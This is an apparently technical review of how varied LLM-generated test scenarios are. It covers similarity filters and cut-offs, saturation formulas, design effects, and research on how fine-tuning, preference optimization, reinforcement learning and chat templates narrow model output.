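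The number of rejected candidates would be more informative. A generator that needed 6,000 attempts to fill the same pool would be much more varied than one that needed 60,000. Auditing the pool with a different embedding model, or having a person read the closest pairs, would also test the filter properly.

Some of the audit's other figures depend less on the filter. The system produced scenarios in four ways, and the median similarity between a scenario and its nearest neighbour was between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on the method. The filter would also have passed a pool with many scenarios just under the limit, so these lower values are evidence of variety.

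However, varied scenarios don't guarantee varied tasks. In this system, a scenario describes only the working context, such as an organization and its software. A separate "task form" sets the type of work and the expected result. When Zhao and colleagues kept the scenarios but removed the task forms, 78.5% of the tasks were software engineering, compared with 54.3% in the full system. System administration fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The duplicate filter could not have prevented this because it compared only contexts. CPIG had the same weakness, as its 50 different word lists did not stop generators from producing identical scenarios.

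A check without a cut-off can miss copies. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 160 workplace scenarios in eight sectors to test whether AI agents share information with the right people. The average similarity was 0.42 over all pairs and 0.66 within a sector, which they took as a sign of low redundancy. But 160 scenarios form 12,720 pairs, so if the pool consisted of 80 scenarios that each appeared twice, the 80 identical pairs would raise the overall average by only about 0.002. Human reviewers also checked the scenarios, which probably protects against copies better than the average does.

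A filter's results also depend on what it compares the items with. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) compared 2,052 candidate programming tasks with existing public benchmarks, looking for shared runs of four code tokens and similar program structure. They removed 41. This filter protects against tasks that a model may have seen in training, but two new tasks could still be copies of each other. In a separate check, tasks from the same prompt had an average word-overlap score of only 0.094, which is good evidence against copied text but weaker evidence against the same programming problem recurring with different names and code.

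### A crowded theme without near-duplicates

A set of scenarios can still concentrate on one topic after a filter has removed the near-duplicates. All three language models that wrote the privacy scenarios produced too many about health, a pattern that Tamber and colleagues call "healthcare domain collapse", even though the system took several steps to keep the scenarios varied. Each scenario began with a first name drawn at random from US birth records. At two stages the model wrote four candidates, and the system kept the one whose attributes were rarest so far.

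A pool of test items could consist entirely of scenarios about health and still pass a similarity filter. In one scenario from the dataset, an outreach manager asks a foundation for $12,500 to run a community health fair. In another, an aid worker emails a logistics officer about households that need extra food, and the records include the children's malnutrition measurements. Both involve health, but no reasonable similarity threshold would treat one as a copy of the other.

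Tamber and colleagues therefore limited each subject area to 25% of the pool and narrower categories to 5%. Such caps depend on accurate labels. In an earlier collection of about 1.3 million generated records, the researchers found medical content in 28% of the records that had no medical label. One of these, the minutes of a university board meeting, had a field for mental health diagnoses. The researchers added another filter to their own system to reject any scenario that has no health label but mentions a medical software tool or any of about 50 health-related terms. In the final dataset, 24.0% of scenarios involve finance and 19.6% involve healthcare.

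Some of the original imbalance may have been reasonable. Medical records are an obvious example of private information, and people asked to write privacy scenarios might favour them too. Tamber and colleagues describe the tendency as strong but don't give the share of health scenarios before the caps, so it is hard to judge how much more often the models chose them than human writers would have.

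### Choosing a cut-off

A developer can set a threshold from data instead of borrowing one. The first step is to draw pairs of items from the whole range of similarity scores, with extra pairs near the top, where most of the difficult cases lie. Two people who can't see the scores then label each pair as near-duplicates or different items. For creativity scenarios, they might ask whether a test taker could reuse the same solution. Plotting the scores of the two groups shows how much they overlap, after reweighting to correct for the extra high-scoring pairs. The developer can then choose the cut-off that minimizes

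cost(θ) = c_m × (near-duplicates missed) + c_r × (different pairs rejected)

where c_m and c_r are the costs of each kind of error. If new items are cheap, wrongly rejecting one costs little, which favours a lower cut-off. A second set of labelled pairs, held back until the end, shows whether the error rates hold up.

An invented example shows how the errors trade off. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 pairs are near-duplicates, and their similarities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other pairs, which contain different items, have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.08. That mean is close to the baseline for different ideas that answer the same request.

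| Cut-off | Near-duplicates caught (of 200) | Different pairs flagged (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 189 | 1,277 |
| 0.85 | 145 | 393 |
| 0.90 | 69 | 86 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 13 |

No single cut-off works well. At 0.80, only about one in eight flagged pairs is a near-duplicate, while at 0.95 the filter misses 92% of near-duplicates. Using two cut-offs is better, with pairs above the higher one rejected automatically and a human reader or a language model judging those in between.

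Real scores can overlap even more. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both proposed eating more fruit but worded it differently, and their ideas had a similarity of 0.37. Two generated ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. A cut-off low enough to catch the first pair would also reject the second.

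Errors on pairs also add up as the pool grows, because each new item is compared with every accepted one. If a fraction f of pairs of different items exceeds the cut-off, and the comparisons are independent, a new idea passes n comparisons with probability (1 − f)^n. In the example, f is 4% at a cut-off of 0.85, so a new idea has a 2% chance of passing when the pool holds 100 items. At a cut-off of 0.95, the chance is 87%. Real comparisons are not independent, so the effect will usually be weaker, but a threshold that works for a pool of 50 may be much too strict for a pool of 5,000. The filter will then reject new ideas, and the generator will seem to have run out of them.

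### Saturation

A generator can also run low on new ideas for real. If it chooses among S equally likely scenarios, the expected number of distinct ones after N runs is

D = S [1 − (1 − 1/S)^N]

With 200 possible scenarios, 200 runs yield about 127 distinct ones, and another 200 runs add only about 46, for a total of about 173. Filtering can remove the roughly 227 duplicates, but it can't add the about 27 scenarios that haven't appeared.

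Uneven probabilities make this worse. The general formula adds up each scenario's chance of appearing at least once:

D = Σ_k [1 − (1 − p_k)^N]

where p_k is the probability of scenario k. Suppose 20 of the 200 scenarios account for 80% of the output, and the other 180 share the remaining 20% equally. After 400 runs, the expected number of distinct scenarios is 85 instead of 173.

Language models choose unevenly. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), models repeatedly picked combinations of concepts for new research projects. The sparse autoencoder, a method for analysing neural networks, appeared in 42.67% of Claude's 300 combinations and 25.67% of Gemini's. With a sampler designed to reach less obvious combinations, the most common concept appeared in only 6.67%.

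Si and colleagues made the best-known measurement of saturation. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt included ten randomly selected papers, the titles of all earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat those ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, had a similarity of no more than 0.80 to every earlier idea. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of new ideas levelled off.

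This is strong evidence of repetition, but the 200 is not a count of all the ideas the model could produce. Ideas on a topic all followed the same format, which raises their similarity, and the comparison included ideas already marked as duplicates. As the list grew, a new idea had more chances to exceed the 0.80 similarity cut-off by coincidence. Si and colleagues chose that cut-off after inspecting pairs by hand, but a slightly higher one would have given a larger count. The model dates from 2024.

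Researchers can avoid an arbitrary cut-off by plotting how similar each new idea is to the most similar earlier idea. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) did this in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* with about 1,200 product ideas from each of two prompting strategies, to see how quickly each strategy exhausted its supply of ideas. A rising curve doesn't prove that the supply is finite, however, because this similarity tends to rise as any pool of ideas grows.

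Deng and colleagues provide a newer count that includes people. Each of 99 people, and each of 99 runs per model, produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas from that session in view. The researchers counted distinct concepts by linking ideas with a similarity above 0.80. They also had GPT-4o sort the ideas by health goal, psychological need and product form, which gives 810 possible combinations.

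| Source of 990 ideas | Distinct concepts | Combinations of categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 68 |
| People | 98.8% | 208 |

People scored well above the models on both measures, and the newer models did not consistently improve on GPT-4o. Gemini had the most distinct concepts of the three models but covered the fewest combinations, so the models' ranking depends on the measure. The human figure of 98.8% is probably too high, because proposals that express the same idea in different words can fall below the duplicate threshold, as in the fruit example.

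In the same data, the share of GPT-4o's ideas that were distinct fell as the pool grew, from 86% in random pools of 100 to 48% in the full set of 990. For people, the share barely changed, from 99.3% to 98.8%. Part of GPT-4o's drop could come from the counting rule, since a larger pool contains more intermediate ideas that link two otherwise separate groups. Either way, a developer can't assume that the duplicate rate in a pilot of 100 items will hold for 1,000.

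### The cost of the redundancy that remains

Redundancy that gets past the filter makes a test less precise than its size suggests. Suppose n scenarios fall into groups of m similar ones, and the scores on two scenarios from the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then

Var = (σ²/n) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single score. The factor in square brackets is what survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of scenarios by it gives the effective sample size:

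n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 500 scenarios in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 91. If a test taker passes half of the scenarios, the correct margin of error is about 10 percentage points, but a calculation that treats the scenarios as independent gives about 4. A developer comparing two models on this test could easily mistake a chance difference for a real one.

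The correlation in the formula is between scores, not embeddings. Two scenarios with a cosine similarity of 0.90 may produce only weakly correlated scores, and two that share little wording may test the same trick. Estimating the correlation requires answers from several people or models, but the developer can do this after the first round of testing and then use the estimate to correct the margin of error.

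Deleting the extra scenarios lowers precision further. Keeping one from each group would leave 50 scenarios, which carry less information than the full set, with its effective sample size of 91, though they take a tenth of the time to administer. Adding more variants to each group helps very little, because with 50 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size approaches 100 but never reaches it. To get the precision of 500 independent scenarios, the generator has to produce more ideas that differ from the first 50.

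## Why trained models repeat themselves

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in one to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In preference optimization, it is trained on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to produce the answer raters preferred and less likely to produce the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

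Fine-tuning has a different objective from reward training and no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the fine-tuning objective penalizes a model for giving too little probability to answers that occur in the data. A model that fitted its examples perfectly would produce answers exactly as varied as those examples, so narrow examples lead to narrow output.

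### How rewards concentrate output

Let y be a complete answer, such as a scenario, and R(y) its reward. Write π_ref(y) for the answer's probability under the reference model, which is the model before reward training, and π(y) for its probability afterwards. Training usually maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a strength set by β. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

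KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

where ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln ζ − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from this known result and ask how varied the optimum is. The constant ζ cancels when they compare two answers:

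π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] × exp((R(y_1) − R(y_2)) / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write two scenarios before training, and one gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds favor the higher-scoring scenario by about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.02, they rise to exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and with β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, they exceed 10^43 to 1. When β is this small, the optimal model almost always writes the higher-scoring scenario, even though a gap of 0.1 may be only scoring noise.

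If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original odds remain. A model that was three times as likely to write about theft as about a broken promise will still be three times as likely, whatever β is. To become equally likely, the rarer scenario would need a reward β ln 3 higher, which is 0.022 when β is 0.02. Reward training therefore does not favour common plots by itself. A scorer that slightly favoured unusual plots would make those dominate instead.

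GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the original odds, and the runs that settled on 2 reversed them. Chance probably contributed, since an answer that happens to come up more often early in training gets more reinforcement and then comes up even more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

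The effect was much smaller on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations with two standard methods. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Training moves a model toward the optimum, but a run that stops early may get only a small part of the way there.

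### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Rewards are rarely exactly equal, and the differences may favour text that is already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. If raters share this tendency, their preferences will reward conventional answers even when an unusual one is just as good. The paper models the reward as

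r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people commonly write. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gap between common and rare answers. For two equally useful scenarios, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 if γ is 2 and 81 to 1 if γ is 4.

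To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5.

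Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be for better writing. Raters who like smooth sentences may not like familiar plots.

The size of the effect is harder to establish than its direction. The researchers measured log-probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Take β = 0.02 and suppose that the rewards are on the same scale as the estimate. Putting α = 0.57 straight into the formula gives γ = 29.5, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into about 10^14 to 1. But if raters respond to the average per fragment, the exponent for a scenario of 150 fragments is only

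1 + 0.57 / (150 × 0.02) = 1.19

and the odds become 3.7 to 1. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that it plays a central role in collapse.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. The study compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model. Three came from the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three from the Instruct version, which answers directly. The other six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

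The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The main measure of variety was the mean pairwise cosine distance between the answers (1 minus their similarity), after any written-out reasoning was removed. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

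| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million answers from only two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Instruct's figure of −38 therefore reflects both rounds of fine-tuning, the second of which restored about 40% of the diversity that the first had removed.

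That recovery is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that the direction of the change depends on the model and the dataset. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more models, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the two datasets also differed in format and content. Preference optimization later removed most of the variety that Instruct had regained, so the broader data had little lasting benefit.

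Reinforcement learning caused only small losses of variety, even though this stage had no penalty for leaving the reference model. β was zero in the formula, so the rewards decided everything. But the rewards were mostly for checkable tasks such as maths and code, so they did little to change the model's stories. Where the rewards did apply, the losses could be large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct.

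In stories, word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final Think model, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which estimates how many stories in a set of 16 are effectively different, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. GX-Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, as word variety rose from 0.41 to about 0.5 and semantic variety fell.

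The word score divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. Base models often repeat phrases within a single text, which may partly explain the low starting score. The trained model's stories had less semantic variety but were much better, and a language-model judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred them only about half the time.

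Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning caused the loss of variety, by making the Think models answer without it. Variety did not recover on most tasks. On stories it rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what training had removed.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety is no loss at all. If a base model gives eight wrong answers to a sum, each different, a model that always gets it right will look less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. Let D_a be the variety among all 16 answers and D_c the variety among the correct ones. The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is then

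(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a)

For example, if training lowers D_a from 0.40 to 0.20 and D_c from 0.30 to 0.18, the share is 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The remaining 40% comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

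The split varies too much for an average to be useful, and it can't be applied to test scenarios, which have no correct answer. IFEval may be the closest comparison, since its prompts also set formal requirements and leave the content fairly open, and most of the loss on IFEval was genuine. To measure the split for scenarios, someone would first have to decide which of the base model's outputs were usable. Many probably wouldn't be, so the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 on stories may overstate how many good plots disappeared.

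### Preferences that predate post-training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue from three kinds of evidence that the sameness begins in the base model and that post-training reveals and strengthens it.

Fortier and colleagues gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests to four models from the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families after each stage of post-training. The average similarity between answers was 0.71 to 0.81 after fine-tuning and 0.81 to 0.84 after the final stage. The requests that drew the most similar answers after one stage nearly always did so after the next. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers have already converged substantially before preference optimization.

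This is more convincing for Olmo than for Tulu. After fine-tuning, the two Tulu models scored 0.71 and 0.73, close to the baseline of about 0.70 that the same embedding model gives for different ideas. Their scores rose to 0.80 and 0.82 only with preference optimization. The comparison also leaves out the base models because they don't reliably follow instructions.

In the second test, a small fine-tuning experiment, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics that none of the training metaphors covered. On average, 39% of the metaphors on a topic used its most common image, such as a river for time. Adding one training example with that image raised the figure to 69%. Adding one with an implausible image, such as a sandwich for time, had no such effect, and the model never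 used that image.

Fortier and colleagues infer that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up limits this claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the training set contained five to seven copies. A commercial dataset may repeat a pattern far more often than seven times in about a thousand examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

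The third test involved no training. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete a sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time". Llama 3.1's completions included unusual images such as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

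A few words in an assistant's voice were thus enough to make base models converge. Part of the contrast may come from the counting method, because many completions of the plain prompt didn't fit the expected format. The base models may also have learned the preference from post-trained assistants. Recent training data contains a good deal of chatbot text, so a base model that reads "Happy to help" may be imitating assistants whose output post-training had already narrowed. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the base models' training data.

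Their results fit those of Karouzos and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A base model can continue many kinds of text, and its output is varied in some contexts and repetitive in others. Post-training keeps the model in the assistant's role, where its output is repetitive. It can also change which metaphor is most common. In that role, the base version of Olmo 3 mostly compared time to a thief, but the sample answers from its post-trained versions all compare it to a river. Whether the same pattern holds for plots remains untested.

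### The chat template

A post-trained model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the template reduces variety. The researchers gave five post-trained models the same tasks both with the full template and as bare instructions, without changing their weights.

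The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories, where it raised the mean pairwise distance by 18% to 122%. In a separate test on a small Llama model, asking for creativity within the template increased variety much less than using the bare instruction. On a set of short everyday stories, the distance was 0.20 with the template, 0.23 with the template and a request for creativity, and 0.38 with the bare instruction. A higher temperature increased variety in both formats, but by less with the template.

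Removing the template also made some models worse at their tasks. One fine-tuned model solved 39% of GSM8K problems with the template and 24% without it. The variety scores were calculated regardless of text quality, so some of the added variety could be off-task text.

Another result from the paper suggests that the markers are only part of the cause. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same data without any template, then prompted it without one. If the markers alone caused the collapse, this copy's stories should have been as varied as those the ordinary model wrote from bare instructions. On one set of stories, the copy closed 80% of the gap in variety between the ordinary model's two formats, but on the other two it closed only 31% and 18%. Leaving out the template may increase variety partly because the prompt no longer looks like the fine-tuning data, so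 the model behaves more like its base version. The template would then be a cue for the assistant's role, much like "Happy to help" in the experiments with base models.

### Causes that a prompt can reach

Most developers of item generators only prompt a finished model, so they can't change its fine-tuning examples, its rewards or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. CPIG's feedback loop doesn't change any of these either. Developers can choose another model, but Karouzos and colleagues' two assistants kept almost the same share of variety despite different training.

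Anyone who runs an open model can omit the template, but commercial chat services generally add it, so their users can't leave it out.

Temperature is easier to change, but it has a limited effect on a strong preference. If a single word decides between two scenarios, a temperature of τ turns odds of r to 1 into r^(1/τ) to 1. At τ = 1.5, odds of 148 to 1 fall only to 28 to 1.

A trained model can still produce much of what it rarely produces by default. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several answers with their probabilities recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used after training can't solve the problem alone, but that may be too pessimistic.

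Developers also choose the exemplars in the prompt, and these alone can narrow the output. When Fortier and colleagues showed the base version of Llama 3.1 three well-known metaphors on other topics, 99% of its metaphors about time used a river or a thief. With three less conventional examples, only 29% did, and the rest contained 26 different images. None of the images in the examples came to dominate the answers. A finished model may respond less strongly, but the result suggests that conventional exemplars can make a generator repetitive even if it never copies them.

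## Whether higher quality costs variety

Post-training made Olmo 3's stories much better and much less varied, but that doesn't mean developers must accept more repetition to get better items. The claim that higher quality comes with less variety can mean that better models produce less varied output than worse ones, that the best items in a pool cover fewer ideas than an equally large random draw, or that good items are more alike than poor ones. The same data can support one of these claims and contradict another.

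Suppose a pool has 50 good scenarios about theft and 50 poor ones about illness, and the good scenarios are as similar to each other as the poor ones are. Keeping the best 20 would leave only theft, while a random 20 would almost certainly include both themes. A better model that wrote well about both themes would raise quality without losing either.

CPIG's joint histogram plots originality against similarity within a pool, so it can show only whether good items are more alike. Most other research compares models or training methods.

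### Counting only usable variety

In a typical comparison, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the base version of Llama 3 8B gave 3.15 times as many different kinds of answer to real chatbot requests as the post-trained version. The post-trained version's answers received 5.95 times the average reward from another language model. These ratios can't be weighed against each other, because many of the base model's answers may be unusable and a ratio of rewards depends on where zero is set on the scale.

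Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine the two concerns in one measure, effective semantic diversity. For a set P of K outputs from the same prompt, it is

E = |{S(g) : g ∈ P, V(g) = 1}| / K

V(g) is 1 if output g is valid (good enough to use) and 0 otherwise. S(g) is the meaning of g, so outputs with the same meaning count once. E is therefore the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of attempts.

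Two hypothetical generators each write 50 items. Generator A's set has 20 valid items, with ten ideas that appear once and five that appear twice. Generator B's set has 45 valid items, with 20 ideas that appear once and five that appear five times.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 20 | 45 |
| Distinct valid items | 15 | 25 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.30 | 0.50 |
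| Distinct share of valid items | 75% | 56% |
| Chance that two random valid items share an idea | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Expected distinct ideas in 20 random valid items | 15 | 13.7 |

B is more repetitive but also more useful, because the developer has 25 items from B and 15 from A after removing duplicates. If a person has to review every candidate, they must review two candidates for each distinct item from B and more than three for each one from A.

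The result changes if the developer needs exactly 20 valid items and doesn't remove duplicates. A then supplies 15 distinct ideas and B about 14. With the pool size fixed, a generator doesn't gain from producing more valid items per attempt, as it would if the number of attempts were fixed.

The distinct shares also exaggerate how repetitive B is, because a generator with more valid items has more chances to repeat itself. In equal samples of 20, B's share would be 68%, so about two thirds of the gap between 75% and 56% comes from the difference in the number of valid items.

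Shypula and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. If a model can express only a finite number of meanings, the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of samples must approach zero as the samples grow. When they compare only valid outputs, whose number differs between models, they therefore use the share of pairs that differ in meaning. With π_k as the share of outputs that have meaning k, this approaches

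1 − Σ π_k²

which doesn't shrink as more outputs arrive. Anyone who reuses the pairwise measure on a mixture of valid and invalid outputs should take the appendix's version. The formula in the main text also counts a valid output and an invalid one as a distinct pair.

### More working programs, with more repeats

The paper's main test uses 108 programming tasks adapted from competition problems. Each task describes the input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, but not what to do with it, so the model can write any function that accepts that input. The test runs each program to check its validity and meaning, so no language model has to judge either. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs.

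Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task from each model, with three prompt formats. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions post-trained by Meta and by the Tulu project. The table shows the difference from fine-tuning alone, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). "Preference-tuned" covers models trained with preference optimization, reinforcement learning or both.

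| Compared with fine-tuning alone | Share of valid programs | Variety among valid programs | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +3.19 | −3.12 | +2.49 |
| All preference-tuned models | +0.97 | −1.31 | +0.77 |

The preference-tuned models resemble generator B. Their valid programs were more repetitive, but they wrote enough additional valid programs that their overall diversity was still higher. Preference optimization without reinforcement learning had a smaller effect (+0.39) that was not statistically significant.

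These values are large partly because average scores differ little between models of the same type. The values don't show how many extra programs a developer would get. The comparison for reinforcement learning also seems to rest on only nine model-prompt pairs, all from the Tulu 3 family.

Validity is easy to achieve here, since a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. The advantage of reinforcement learning remained (+3.14) when every output also had to be a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. Still, much of the benefit comes from code that doesn't crash. Test items have no close equivalent to running without crashing, because a fluent scenario can still be useless for measuring creativity.

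### Stories, where the gains and losses nearly cancel

For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of sampled pairs. The score for two stories g and h is

d(g, h) = V(g) × V(h) × [1 − Sim(g, h)]

where V is now a quality score between 0 and 1. Two excellent stories with the same plot score low, as do two incoherent stories with different plots.

According to the paper's summary statistics, effective semantic diversity was much higher in preference-tuned models than in fine-tuned ones (+1.54), and higher still with reinforcement learning (+2.76). The raw scores in the appendix don't show this. The next table gives their averages over the three prompt formats, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 models built on it.

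| Version | Story quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After preference optimization | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

Fine-tuning doubled effective semantic diversity. The later stages made the stories much better but halved their variety, so the combined score barely changed. Reinforcement learning raised the score in four of the nine pairs of Tulu 3 models and lowered it in five. Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models did worse than their base models in all six comparisons.

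The raw scores roughly match what the formula gives for these levels of quality and variety, so they seem more trustworthy than the summary statistics. They still show that a better model can be less varied without being less useful, but they don't support the stronger claim that preference tuning yields more usable variety in stories than fine-tuning does.

The balance also depends on the formula, which multiplies by quality twice, once for each story, so doubling the quality of both stories quadruples the score. A developer who already finds the fine-tuned model's stories good enough would see the later stages mainly as a loss of variety.

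Model size had a weaker effect. Larger models had higher effective semantic diversity than smaller ones, by 0.26 standard deviations for programs and 0.53 for stories. Models with around 500 million parameters often produced the largest number of distinct programs relative to their size, so one approach may be to sample heavily from a small model and discard the failures. However, 32 samples per task are too few to show whether small models' outputs start to repeat sooner.

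### Ten thousand invented people

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied much shorter outputs in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They asked each model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format, and counted an output as valid if it followed the format. This task is the closest in all the material on quality and variety to writing short test items from a single prompt, although a persona, unlike a test item, isn't meant to measure anything.

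The last column below multiplies the other two to estimate the number of different first names.

| Model | Valid outputs | Different first names per valid output | Different first names in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.5% | 30.5% | 1,390 |
| The same, fine-tuned on its valid outputs | 99.6% | 22.2% | 2,210 |
| The same, after standard online preference optimization | 99.99% | 11.6% | 1,160 |
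| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.6% | 255 |

Fine-tuning lowered the share of names that were different but raised the total number of different names, as in the example of generators A and B. Standard preference optimization repeated names so often that nearly perfect formatting couldn't make up for it. GPT-4o followed the format every time but produced only about 38 different occupations. A more reliable model can therefore supply more or less usable variety, depending on how many format errors there are to fix. When there are few, usable variety depends on how often the model repeats itself.

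### Training for both

Lanchantin and colleagues then changed which answers the model learns to prefer. Standard preference optimization contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, sorts a set of answers by reward and forms one group from those near the top and another from those near the bottom. It uses the most unusual answer in the top group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the bottom group as the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets the width of both groups as a share of the range of rewards. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as standard preference optimization.

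In the persona task, where every valid output had the same reward, the method favoured unusual ones. Averaged over names, cities and occupations, distinct values made up 54.1% of valid outputs, compared with 8.5% after standard online training. The "45.6%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points, and the share rose more than sixfold. Quality ratings from a separate model barely changed.

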